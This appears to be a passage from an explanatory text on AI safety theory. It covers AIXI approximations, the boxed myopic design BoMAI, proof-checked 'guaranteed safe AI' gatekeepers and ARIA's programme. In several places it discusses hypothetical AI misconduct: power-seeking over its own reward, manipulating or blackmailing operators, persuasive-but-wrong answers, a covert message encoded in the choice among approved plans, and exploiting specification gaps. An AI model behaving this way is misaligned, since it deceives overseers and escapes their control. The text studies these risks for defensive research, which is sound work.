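Hutter also noted that AIXItl ignores a good program if there is no short proof that its claims are honest. The programs also take over from each other in the middle of a task, which he compared to continuing someone else's game of chess. Still, he thought he had reduced AI to "(mere) computational questions", and that this was a nontrivial result. He was right, since no earlier definition of a general agent had been so complete. But breaking RSA is also a computational question, so the reduction doesn't tell us whether anyone can build a useful approximation.

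### How MC-AIXI-CTW works

Veness and colleagues built an approximation of AIXI, called MC-AIXI-CTW, that runs on an ordinary workstation because it replaces both parts that make AIXI impossible to run.

*Context-tree weighting* replaces the sum over programs. It turns the agent's history into a string of bits and predicts each new bit from the ones just before it. A prediction tree determines how far back to look. For example, a tree might use only the last bit if that was a 1, but the last two bits if it was a 0. For each pattern of recent bits, the method counts which bits came next. If 0 has followed a pattern a times and 1 has followed it b times, the predicted chance of another 1 is (b + ½) ÷ (a + b + 1). After two 0s and seven 1s, this chance is 75 per cent.

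Nobody knows in advance which tree is best, so the method averages the predictions of all trees up to a maximum depth. It gives smaller trees more weight, much as AIXI gives more weight to shorter programs. There are 26 trees of depth 3 or less and 458,330 of depth 5 or less, and each further level roughly squares the number. But the trees share so many branches that the method can calculate the exact average by updating a single path for each bit.

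*Monte Carlo tree search* replaces full planning. In the group's version of Pac-Man, there are 4 actions and 65,536 possible observations. Looking four moves ahead would mean comparing about 5 × 10^21 futures, ignoring differences in reward. The program uses its predictions to simulate one future at a time. It mostly tries actions that did well in earlier simulations, but sometimes tries ones it has tried less often. When a simulation reaches a situation that is new to the search, the program chooses random actions up to the horizon. It then adds up the rewards and updates its estimate for each action along the way. After several hundred simulations, it picks the action with the best estimate.

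| In AIXI | In MC-AIXI-CTW | What the change gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Every program | Trees that look back 32 to 96 bits | Patterns that depend on older events |
| Every future up to the horizon | 500 simulated futures per move during learning | Certainty of finding the best plan |
| A horizon as long as the agent's life | A horizon of 2 to 12 moves | Plans that take longer to pay off |
| Exploration when its expected benefit is worth the cost | Random moves that become rarer over time | Deliberate experiments with a distant benefit |

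### Mazes, poker and Pac-Man

Veness and colleagues tested the program on nine problems. Eight were small: three mazes, two versions of the tiger problem, tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moved at random, rock-paper-scissors against a slightly predictable opponent, and a simple form of poker with three cards. The program started without knowing the rules and came close to the best possible score on all eight. It matched or beat two rival learning programs. It sometimes needed a lot of practice, such as 500,000 turns for tic-tac-toe and 5 million for poker.

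To measure how much the tree search contributed, they also replaced it with a simpler planner that only compared the possible next moves. The scores hardly changed on most of the small problems, perhaps because most of them needed little planning. But on the harder tiger problem, where the agent has to listen before it stands up to open a door, the average reward fell from 3.97 per turn to −0.97.

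Pac-Man was the ninth problem and by far the largest, with about 10^60 possible states. The agent could only detect walls next to it, see food and ghosts in a straight line, and smell nearby food. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts, and it improved with more experience and more simulations. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight. Nobody knows the best possible score for this version of the game, so we can't tell how far the agent was from it.

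The erratic behaviour may come from the approximations. Each move in Pac-Man takes up 26 bits, so the agent's 96-bit memory covers fewer than four moves. The agent also planned only four moves ahead while it was learning. In an empty corridor, it would have had no record of where it came from and found no reward within its planning range.

### Which theorems survive

Veness and colleagues proved that their AIXI approximation's predictions improve quickly if the rules stay the same and recent history is enough to predict what happens next. This guarantee is narrower than AIXI's, which covers any environment that a program can generate. It excludes Pac-Man, because whether a corridor still has food can depend on what the agent did twenty moves earlier. The group did not claim that the guarantee covered Pac-Man, and they said it would be unrealistic to expect their program to cope with real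 images or sound.

Monte Carlo tree search has a similar gap. It converges on the best plan as the number of simulations goes to infinity, but this guarantees nothing about the quality of the plan it finds after 500 simulations.

Another theorem shows that, in environments where no mistake is permanent, an ideal version of the agent would eventually earn nearly as much reward on average as the best possible agent. Veness and colleagues admitted that their argument for extending this result to their actual program wasn't completely rigorous. Assuming that no mistake is permanent is reasonable for Pac-Man, where the game restarts when a ghost catches the agent, but a safety design matters most when a mistake is permanent.

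MC-AIXI-CTW therefore shows that AIXI can inspire a working program, but the results on the nine problems are evidence about that program, not the ideal agent.

### The choice hidden in the letter U

AIXI's equation depends on a choice of universal computer, although Hutter had described AIXI as a theory without adjustable parameters. The choice matters because a program's length depends on the computer it is written for, so a task that takes 10 bits on one computer might take 500 on another. This makes little difference to prediction, because changing the computer adds only a limited number of errors, but Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it can make an enormous difference to an agent that acts.

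The choice of U determines the agent's *prior*, the probability it gives each possible environment before it has any experience. Leike and Hutter constructed a *dogmatic prior*, which gives a very high probability to an environment that gives no reward forever if the agent ever departs from a particular policy. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure it is in this environment, and its policy earns 2 per cent of the maximum reward. Another policy could earn 100 per cent, but the agent expects at most 1 per cent from trying it, so it keeps following its current one. It never discovers its mistake, because as long as it follows that policy, it sees the same things whether or not the punishment is real.

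An agent with a prior like this can do worse than chance. If the policy predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong, AIXI will follow it and be right a third of the time, while coin flips would be right half the time. The paper also shows that, for some choices of U, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy possible, according to a measure of intelligence that Hutter helped invent.

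AIXI is also *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that this is true of every policy, so it gives no reason to prefer AIXI. For any policy, however foolish, some environment rewards it and penalizes all others. They concluded that "no nontrivial and non-subjective optimality results for AIXI remain".

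The bounded version has a similar problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a prior that stops AIXItl from taking any action at all.

Leike and Hutter acknowledged that these choices of U were unnatural, but there is no accepted definition of a natural one, and they described an attempt to find one as "remarkable but unsuccessful". Their results show that the equation alone doesn't guarantee success, not that AIXI would fail with a sensible U. Anyone who wants to rely on the equation therefore also has to justify their choice of U.

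AIXI can also escape a bad prior by exploring more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a possible environment at random, weighted by how likely it seems, and acts for a while as if it were the real one. The random moves in MC-AIXI-CTW probably help in the same way, so the crude approximation may be better than the ideal agent in this respect. But exploration can be dangerous. Leike and Hutter pointed out that BayesExp, an agent with a stronger guarantee, has to try actions even when it predicts that they are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

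### A reward maximiser in a sealed room

AIXI has a more basic safety problem, because it tries to get as much reward as possible by any means available. In 2003, Hutter warned that intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten the people who reward them. He also thought AIXI would probably resist tampering directly with its own reward, at least where the reward was tied to survival, because tampering was unlikely to help it survive. But in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter argued that AIXI would eventually seek arbitrary power to control its reward, and they proposed a design that would not.

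Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, is a design that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and BoMAI receives no reward for any steps that remain. BoMAI is "myopic" because it only tries to maximise its reward for the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and the episode is over by then, so gaining power outside the room can't increase that reward.

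BoMAI also explores differently from AIXI, by letting a human mentor choose its actions in some episodes. It does this more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. Cohen and colleagues proved that the probability of needing the mentor falls towards zero, and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

Cohen and colleagues found a subtle flaw in their own argument about the door. BoMAI has to learn what its reward is, and it might come to believe that its reward is the number stored in the computer rather than the number the operator typed. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting something outside that later changed the stored number. Both beliefs fit the evidence equally well if nobody has ever tampered with the memory.

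Their solution was to penalise memory use. A model of the world that includes the effects of BoMAI's actions outside the room should need more memory during an episode than one that treats the outside world as frozen. They multiplied a model's prior weight by β, a number between 0 and 1, for each unit of memory it uses during an episode. If β is 0.5, a model that needs 10 extra units starts with about a thousandth of the weight. The main safety theorem is that as β approaches 0, the chance that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on *benign* models approaches 1. In a benign model, BoMAI's reward doesn't depend on what its actions in that episode cause outside the room.

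### What the safety theorem assumes

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- BoMAI's set of possible models includes the true one. In practice this means simulating the entire world, along with a vast number of alternatives.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one.
- No information leaves the room while the door is closed.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

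The assumption about memory is the most doubtful. It sounds plausible, but it has to hold for every accurate model in an enormous set, including some very strange ones. Cohen and colleagues looked at a public leaderboard of learning programs and found that the better programs used more memory in larger environments. They presented this only as a sign that the assumption is testable, and it falls far short of showing that no compact but dangerous model exists.

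The theorem also shows only that BoMAI will *eventually* be unambitious, not when. A stronger memory penalty makes the final result more certain, but it probably also slows learning. Suppose β is 0.01 and the true model needs 100 more units of memory than a simpler, wrong one. The true model then starts out 10^200 times less likely than the wrong one. If each episode provides evidence that favours the true model by ten to one, the two will become equally likely after 200 episodes. A realistic model of a room with a person in it would surely need far more than 100 extra units.

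Cohen and colleagues answered the worry about this early period informally. BoMAI should learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, and the mentor could deliberately teach it this. Because BoMAI never sees the outside world directly, it should take much longer to learn enough to make elaborate plans there. This seems reasonable, but it is an argument about how learning would probably go, which the theorem doesn't cover.

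The paper discusses two objections to how the design would work in practice. One is that BoMAI is rewarded for convincing the operator, so it has a reason to give persuasive answers rather than correct ones. The paper's reply is that this failure isn't dangerous, because people can discover the mistake and try again. The operators could also ask BoMAI for the best argument against its previous proposal. This works well for a faulty mathematical proof, but it is less reassuring for a new drug or machine, since people may make it before they find the fault.

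The other objection is that BoMAI might blackmail the operator by threatening to cause harm outside the room. Cohen and colleagues answered that BoMAI can only affect the outside world through the operator, who could defeat any threat by doing nothing after leaving. This is a good answer as long as the operator recognises the threat and stays calm, but an operator who doesn't realise they are carrying out BoMAI's plan can't decide to stop.

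BoMAI is still impractical, and Cohen and colleagues called it "wildly intractable". *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, also described it as impractical, but argued that a design for unambitiousness would suddenly matter once people could approximate general intelligence. Engineers could copy the room and the short episodes, but the memory penalty would be much harder to transfer to a neural network, because a network doesn't choose from a list of programs with known memory limits. Its designers would need a new argument that it had learned a benign model.

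### An agent that is part of its world

The problem with the stored reward arises because BoMAI's computer is part of the world it predicts. AIXI's equation treats the agent as something outside the environment that sends in actions and receives observations, and nothing in the environment can change how it chooses. But a real machine can break, run out of power or have its memory altered.

Hutter had noticed a version of this problem in 2003. A robot that starts with no knowledge may work perfectly until its battery is almost empty, then stop for good before it learns about recharging. He thought such robots would need some built-in abilities to survive, but the equation doesn't specify them.

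Researchers call this the problem of *embedded agency*. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to state the usual complaints about AIXI precisely and prove that the failures occur. They focused on a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its observations, instead of treating its actions as coming from outside the world. They also assessed how much progress other variants of AIXI had made towards a successful theory of embedded agency.

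Other agents cause a related difficulty. AIXI assumes that some program could generate its environment, but no program can generate the behaviour of another AIXI. If two AIXIs met, each would violate the assumption behind the other's guarantees. This is awkward for a theory of general intelligence, because any capable agent in the real world will have to deal with other agents.

### A definition as a guide to research

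Hutter and his colleagues never claimed that AIXI was ready to build. Veness and colleagues said it was best understood as a standard of optimal behaviour, like the minimax rule for games. A minimax player chooses the move that leaves it best off if its opponent always makes the best reply. No computer can apply the rule to every possible game of chess, but it still gave programmers a target to approximate. Cohen and colleagues wrote that nobody could have conceived of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, without minimax.

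The comparison is helpful, but it makes AIXI look slightly better than it is. Programmers could run minimax in full on small games such as tic-tac-toe and cut it short on larger ones, so they could see how much each shortcut weakened play. Nobody can run AIXI in full on any problem to check its approximations in the same way. Both of the main methods in MC-AIXI-CTW existed before Veness and colleagues adapted them. AIXI contributed a way to fit them together, with one supplying the probabilities that the other needed for planning. That is a useful role for a blueprint, though much less than one might expect from the equation.

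AIXI's exact definition has probably been most useful to people looking for its faults. It allowed Leike and Hutter to prove that a dogmatic prior ruins AIXI. Cohen and colleagues found the problem with the stored reward while trying to prove that their own design was safe. Nobody could prove anything comparable about a module for "perceiving joy in nearby humans" without first specifying how it works.

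## World model, specification and verifier: what each part must deliver

Guaranteed safe AI relies much less on what an AI has learned than BoMAI did, whose safety depended on what it would eventually learn about the world. Before the AI acts, it must provide a proof that the action is acceptable, and a simple program checks the proof, so people don't need to know whether the AI means well. People must still provide a description of the world and a statement of what is acceptable, both precise enough to use in a proof. So far, these have been harder to provide than the proofs.

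### Proofs are hard to find and easy to check

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) relies on the fact that even a superintelligent AI can't prove a false theorem. A proof is a string of symbols. With 50 possible symbols, there are about 10^170 strings of length 100, so finding a proof can be extremely hard. But to check one, a computer only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier steps by a permitted rule. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a 300-line checker for the proof language Metamath. An untrusted AI can therefore search for proofs, as long as people trust the checker and the machine that runs it.

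Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to extend *proof-carrying code*, an idea from the 1990s in which a program comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. People would write the specification with AI's help. AI would then discover a way to do the task, write the program and prove that it met the specification. The program would generally not be a neural network, because the inner workings of those seemed too messy to verify. Special hardware, which they imagined in data centres, drones and DNA synthesis machines, would run only programs with valid proofs. They called their approach the only path to AI that is guaranteed to be safe.

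The next year, both of them joined fifteen other researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, in a broader proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). It set out the three-part design and allowed weaker guarantees than a full proof, such as a proven upper limit on the probability of harm. It also required the world model to cover every future effect of the AI that is relevant to the specification.

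Their main argument for this effort is that tests can miss failures. If a self-driving car travels a million miles safely, they suggest, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is a little generous, because a car that fails at exactly that rate still has a 37 per cent chance of completing the million miles without a failure. A test provides little evidence about conditions that didn't occur in it, and someone who wants to cause a failure will look for those conditions. A proof covers every case the world model allows, including cases nobody thought to test.

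### Switching off a power line

Suppose two power lines, A and B, supply a town of 40,000 homes, and each line can safely carry 100 megawatts. An AI controls the grid and plans to switch off line A for an hour so engineers can repair it.

1. The AI sends this proposal to the gatekeeper with a proof attached.
2. According to the world model, the town will use between 70 and 90 megawatts during that hour, and the lines will lose up to 5 per cent on top. With line A off, line B has to carry everything.
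3. The safety specification limits each line to 100 megawatts.
4. The proof establishes that line B will carry at most 90 × 1.05, or 94.5 megawatts, for any demand in the range.
5. The verifier checks the proof, and the gatekeeper lets the command through.

If a cold front pushes demand to 98 megawatts, line B has to carry 102.9 megawatts and overloads, even though the proof is correct. The proof showed that the line would be safe only if demand stayed within the range.

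Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the running system for signs that the world model is wrong, with a trusted backup ready to take over. For example, a simple program could switch line A back on when demand goes above 90. They also suggest verifying plans for short periods. If the world model has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong in any hour, a plan proven safe for a day has at least a 97.6 per cent chance of being safe in reality. For a year-long plan, that minimum falls to about 0.02 per cent. The true chance of safety might be much higher, since a wrong forecast often does no harm, but the proof no longer guarantees anything useful.

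An AI that can only propose safe actions can still choose among them. If 1,024 different repair schedules all pass the check, the AI's choice of schedule can carry a 10-bit message, perhaps to another copy of itself. The designers could demand a proof that only one answer is acceptable, so that the AI could only give that answer or refuse. But most practical problems, including scheduling repairs, have many acceptable answers.

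### Eleven levels of verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues graded the ways of building each part by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
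| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for a few manageable properties | Tests that fill in a template at random |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physics | Formal rules in which neural networks define some of the concepts | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | AI-written rules in parts that people have audited | The same search, guided by the AI's internal states |
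| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with known coverage after a limited time |
| 9 | – | – | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

They wrote that strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or higher. Engineers had already reached that level for some ordinary systems. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, companies were routinely using automated provers to check chip designs by 2000, and a team had proved properties of a whole operating-system kernel, seL4, with enormous effort.

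Level 3 specifications were also routine. Engineers write formal rules that stop robots from colliding with things and keep drones within safe limits. Researchers had made partial attempts at a general definition of harm, which would belong on level 6, but a level 7 specification only describes what would be nice to have.

Engineers have also written world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-written models on level 4 or 5, which seems too high for the cars, since nobody has derived the behaviour of other drivers from physics. For complicated systems such as an economy, they expect that AI would have to learn or write the model.

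The paper also sketches eight applications, which vary greatly in how much a builder could learn from them. One is translating a C program into Rust. The specification is that the new program does the same as the old one and lacks certain kinds of security flaw, and the world model consists of the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. A programmer could make all of this exact. Another application is an AI doctor. Its specification is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, and its world model is "a model of the human body". If that phrase were replaced with a meaningless label such as G0034, as in McDermott's renaming test, almost no content would remain, although the paper gives this world model about as much space as the first.

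### A world model can be true and useless

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objected that the three-part design moves the problem without solving it, because somebody now has to convince him that the world model matches the world. He said he likes formal verification, and he maintained a widely used tool for testing software, but he would rather researchers worked out directly what could go wrong.

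One proposal he criticized was Tegmark and Omohundro's idea that DNA synthesis machines should run only with a proof of safety. He thought this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since nobody yet knows what much of the genetic material in the human body does. An exact prediction also needs initial measurements. In 2024, researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, roughly a millionth of the whole organ, and the data took up 1.4 million gigabytes.

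Defenders of the design reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can be a *sound overapproximation*, whose bounds always contain the truth but may be much wider than necessary. The grid's world model predicted only that the town would use between 70 and 90 megawatts of electricity. A DNA machine could likewise reject any sequence that codes for a protein that might help a virus enter a human cell. Scientists would have to model how proteins interact on a tiny patch of cell membrane, which is difficult but far easier than simulating a body. The rule would also block some useful gene therapies, and it wouldn't stop anyone from making a virus that destroys crops.

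An even simpler option is to have the machine make only the sequences on an approved list. The proof then needs no biology, but it doesn't cover mistakes by the committee that has to decide what goes on the list.

A world model's bounds can be correct but too wide for the gatekeeper to approve any action. The town's 40,000 homes use about 2 kilowatts each on average, or 80 megawatts in total, but suppose each home could use up to 10 kilowatts. If the world model assumes nothing about how people behave, it must allow for demand of up to 400 megawatts. With losses, the town might then need 420 megawatts, so the gatekeeper can't let the AI switch off line A. It can't approve leaving both lines on either, because each might have to carry 210 megawatts.

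To get a useful bound, the designers need an assumption about people. They might assume that households act more or less independently, so the chance of everyone cooking at once is negligible. This usually works, but British grid operators have long had to prepare for huge numbers of viewers putting the kettle on when a popular television programme ends. A hacker who controlled enough electric heaters could cause a similar surge deliberately.

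Dalrymple and colleagues propose treating human behaviour in much this way. The world model allows a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must confirm that the plan is safe for every one of them. That seems promising where safety depends on totals, such as a whole town's demand. It is much less promising for a chatbot, because somebody could misuse almost any advice. The advice can pass only if the set excludes that person, in which case the guarantee doesn't cover them.

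Bounds also tend to widen as a model forecasts further ahead. Suppose the forecast is 80 megawatts, give or take 2 in the first hour, and this margin doubles every hour. Line B can then provably supply the town alone for three hours, since in the third hour it carries at most 88 × 1.05, or 92.4 megawatts. In the fourth hour the upper bound rises to 96 × 1.05, or 100.8 megawatts, and the proof fails.

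Control engineers handle this well by letting an untrusted controller run the system only while a simpler, trusted one could still bring it back to safety. The proof then only has to cover the next few steps and the route back. This method requires a safe state to return to, which a power grid usually has but a released virus doesn't.

Dalrymple and colleagues have two more general replies to the complaint that the world is too complicated to model. One is that an AI can only be very dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and it could hardly do that if accurate models of the world were impossible. This is a good reason to think such models can exist, but a much weaker reason to think people can read and check them. They themselves doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to understand.

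The other reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, and it is an advantage over leaving them buried in training data. But a proof based on such a model may tempt a grid operator to do without the spare transmission line, whereas an operator who relies on tests usually knows that the tests might have missed something.

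### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's proposal, *Scientist AI*, aims to make the world model represent its own uncertainty. A system trained to find the single best explanation of its data can be confidently wrong in a new situation. Scientist AI would instead consider many possible theories and give each a probability based on the evidence. It would explain and predict but have no goals of its own, and it could be used to estimate whether another AI's proposed action would do harm. In 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.

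Suppose the data fit two theories of the town's demand. Under the first, which is 95 per cent probable, demand never exceeds 90 megawatts. Under the second, a cold front would switch on thousands of electric heaters and raise demand to 110 megawatts. A system that uses only the more probable theory will approve switching off line A. A Scientist AI would report that the plan has up to a 5 per cent chance of overloading line B, and if the specification allows only 0.1 per cent, the gatekeeper would reject the plan.

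This helps only if the second theory is among those the system considers. Calculating the exact probability of every theory usually takes too much computing. Dalrymple and colleagues describe methods that train a neural network to pick theories roughly in proportion to their probabilities, and the results should become more accurate with a larger network and more training. But as with the approximations of AIXI, the grid operator can't use a guarantee about unlimited computing to work out how wrong the answer might be this afternoon. The network could give the cold-front theory a probability of 0.01 per cent, and the plan would pass.

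### What a specification leaves out

The grid's specification requires only that no line ever carry more than 100 megawatts, so it doesn't cover the safety of engineers repairing a line. If demand goes above 90 megawatts while engineers are repairing line A, the backup program switches the line back on and may electrocute them. The system still meets its specification because every line stays within the limit.

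A real power company has strict rules about working on live lines, which would prevent this mistake. But people wrote those rules after learning of the danger, often from accidents, and someone has to remember to include them in the specification. Even simple specifications can have such gaps. If a sorting program is only required to return a list of numbers in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement. The specification also needs to say that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

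A capable AI makes gaps more serious because it searches for the best plan the rules allow. An AI that has to keep both lines below 100 megawatts as cheaply as possible might cut off part of the town. If the designers forbid this, it might lower the voltage until lights dim and motors overheat. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem, often called Goodhart's law. A measure that tracks what people want in normal situations can stop tracking it once someone tries hard to score well on it.

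One proposed precaution is to require specifications that an AI can satisfy completely. An AI told to keep the load below 100 megawatts can finish the job, whereas one told to make the load as small as possible always has a reason to go further. Setting a fixed limit removes some of that pressure, but the AI presumably has another goal, such as saving money. If the cheapest plan exploits a gap in the rules, that goal will lead the AI to choose it.

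Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that computer security is easy to specify, because it is simple to state formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. In the same discussion they repeat a claim, which the US Air Force has denied, that for 15 years the code preventing an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. If the claim were true, a lock verified to meet such a specification would still have opened for anyone who tried eight zeros, because that was the valid code.

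Defenders reasonably reply that other people can read a formal specification and object to it. A regulator could ask the grid company why its rules don't mention repair crews. Nobody can do the same with a neural network that has learned what to avoid from thousands of examples. Dalrymple and colleagues think that having a readable specification would make democratic oversight easier, and they add that AI could help by suggesting missing rules or finding cases where two versions of a specification disagree. People using other approaches to AI safety also have to state what they want at some point, and they often do so less clearly.

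Auditing works best when the auditor knows what to look for. An electrical engineer would probably notice the missing rule about repairs, but nobody has comparable experience with what a much more capable AI might try. Long specifications are also hard to check, because even 200 rules form 19,900 pairs that might conflict.

Designers can avoid some of this by specifying a system as a whole. Nobody knows how to define formally what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image, but designers can define what counts as a collision between a car and a person. "Harmful advice" still lacks a definition. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a formal one would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world. They also note that people disagree about some cases anyway.

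### Verifying an AI or only its answers

Hatfield-Dodds also thought that large neural networks were far too big to verify. Even a small language model contains billions of numbers, and existing tools can't prove much that is useful about a model that size. Treating the numbers as exact real numbers makes the proofs easier but can make their conclusions wrong, because computers round. For example, in a common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216.

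In the three-part design, however, the verifier usually only has to check what the neural network proposes, such as a schedule for the power lines or a piece of code, rather than the network itself. This answers the objection wherever an action is simple enough to prove things about. Where people want the network's own judgement, as when it recognises a face or replies to a question, there may be nothing simpler to check. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that AI could turn what a network has learned into ordinary code. Hatfield-Dodds doubted that such code would ever match machine learning at what machine learning does best, and companies won't pay for a verified system that works much worse than an unverified one.

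There has been some progress on proofs about neural networks. *TorchLean* (2026) describes neural networks in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and accounts for rounding. In one test on small networks of the sort that read handwritten digits, a graphics processor did the heavy calculations and Lean checked the results, so nobody had to trust the processor. But most of the proof is about a formal description of the network. As the paper explains, a successful result doesn't mean that all the outside software that runs the network is correct.

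*Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, a 2026 keynote abstract for the programming-languages conference PLDI, disputes the claim that formal methods can't cope with the largest AI systems. It promises ways to certify properties such as writing secure code or avoiding catastrophic conversations, with guarantees that generalise better than ordinary tests. Such guarantees would be useful even if they fell well short of proving that everything a chatbot says is safe.

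Hardware can also make a proof stop applying. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in their hardware. In one well-known attack, a program reads the same row of a memory chip so many times that bits in neighbouring rows change. This can happen even if the verified software is flawless, because the proof depends on memory keeping what the program stores in it.

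A buyer also has to know that the machine it receives is the one the proof covers. The grid company might receive a valid proof for one controller and a box containing a slightly different one. Cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant chips can help, but somebody has to inspect the chips, so the buyer has to trust more than a 300-line checker. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) treats a proof's meaning as dependent on the property, the model, the assumptions and simplifications, and the match between the formal version and the real system.

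### Cheap proofs

Formal proofs used to be so expensive that few companies considered them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that ranks formal verification ninth in importance, notes that few software engineers could use the tools and that the work took enormous labour. AI has started to change this rapidly.

In 2020, an OpenAI system proved 56.5 per cent of a set of Metamath theorems, and two years later a Meta system proved 82.6 per cent. In 2025, Tegmark and colleagues gave language models more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked for code that provably met them. The models succeeded 82 per cent of the time in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof. The success rate was 44 per cent in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, and 27 per cent in Lean. The problems in each language were different, so the languages may not account for the whole gap. On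 a narrower task in Dafny, where the models only had to complete proofs, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year.

Specialists noticed a further jump soon afterwards. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) calls the best models of late 2025 a step change and suggests that projects that once took heroic effort might soon become ordinary. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) lists several large results, including 91,000 lines of verified mathematics about the gaps between prime numbers and 986,000 lines of AI-written economics. The paper, by another specialist who used many AI systems to verify his own work, reports that machine checking was "not only economical but essential to productivity".

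These are two experts' experiences, and the second warns that his may not apply to other people. But they fit the benchmark results, and together they are good evidence against the old objection that proofs take too much work. Critics who said in 2023 that AI would not be able to write the proofs in time now look wrong, at least for code and mathematics.

The world model and the specification have not obviously improved as fast as the verifier. AI learns to write proofs quickly because a checker can reject every bad attempt within seconds, millions of times over. No program can check in the same way whether a demand forecast allows for cold fronts or whether a list of rules reflects what the town wants, which is a reason to expect slower progress on these two parts.

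A training method that Dalrymple and colleagues describe runs into this difficulty. They want one AI to translate ordinary mathematics into formal statements and another to try to prove them. A translation counts as correct if the second AI proves it and it helps to prove other statements just as the original did. This is a sensible filter, but a slightly wrong translation can also be true and useful. Somebody will probably notice such a mistake in mathematics eventually, but a mistake in a safety rule might be discovered only when an AI exploits it.

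If writing proofs takes up 60 per cent of the work of verifying a grid controller, and the world model and specification take up the rest, then automating the proofs entirely with AI would make the whole job at most 2.5 times as fast. To go faster, engineers would also need help with the world model and specification, which researchers are working on. ARIA, a British government research agency, is funding both new mathematical foundations and teams that apply today's methods to real problems.

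Proofs that take little effort to produce would still be very useful where the world model is simple and people broadly agree on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues mention login systems that nobody can enter without the right credentials, and chips that stop working outside a permitted area. They also expect the cost per system to fall once good specifications exist, because developers could reuse them for the next AI. This saving depends on the next AI doing the same job. The grid company could reuse its rules about line loads for years, but it would have to write new ones once it let the AI negotiate with customers.

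## Two tests of the verifier design: a British research programme and a wager over a lock

The three-part design would be much easier to judge if someone built all the parts for a real task and let critics try to break the result. ARIA began a £59m programme in mid-2024 to do this in industries such as energy and medicine. Later that year, two people who disagreed about the design bet on whether anyone could do it for a mechanical lock. Neither has led to a working example so far. ARIA changed its plans before it had one, and nobody seems to have attempted the lock.

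### ARIA's plan in 2024

The programme, Safeguarded AI, followed the design that David Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed, and Dalrymple was its first director. His successor, Nora Ammann, writes in a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that ARIA originally wanted to show that the most capable AI systems could do economically valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that people should use powerful AI only through gatekeepers. The demonstration mattered because governments would probably be reluctant to require a gatekeeper that nobody had seen working.

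ARIA divided the work into three strands, which have since changed:

| Strand | Plan in 2024 | Plan in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Languages and software for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs, mainly to control physical systems | Similar tools for a much wider range of systems, with more money |
| Machine learning | £18m for a non-profit to develop AI that could use the tools | Cancelled |
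| Applications | Gatekeepers for uses such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications | Verified security software, which hired attackers try to break |

The original strands depended on each other. In an energy project, engineers would have used the tools to write the world model and the specification, the AI from the machine-learning strand would have supplied plans with proofs, and an applications team would have deployed the system. ARIA set a demanding test in advance. On the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, it wrote that success would depend on showing that the programme's gatekeeper "actually works in a safety-critical domain".

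### The cancelled £18 million

The machine-learning strand was to receive about 30 per cent of the programme's budget. ARIA first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, but in November 2025 it cancelled the strand before choosing a winner.

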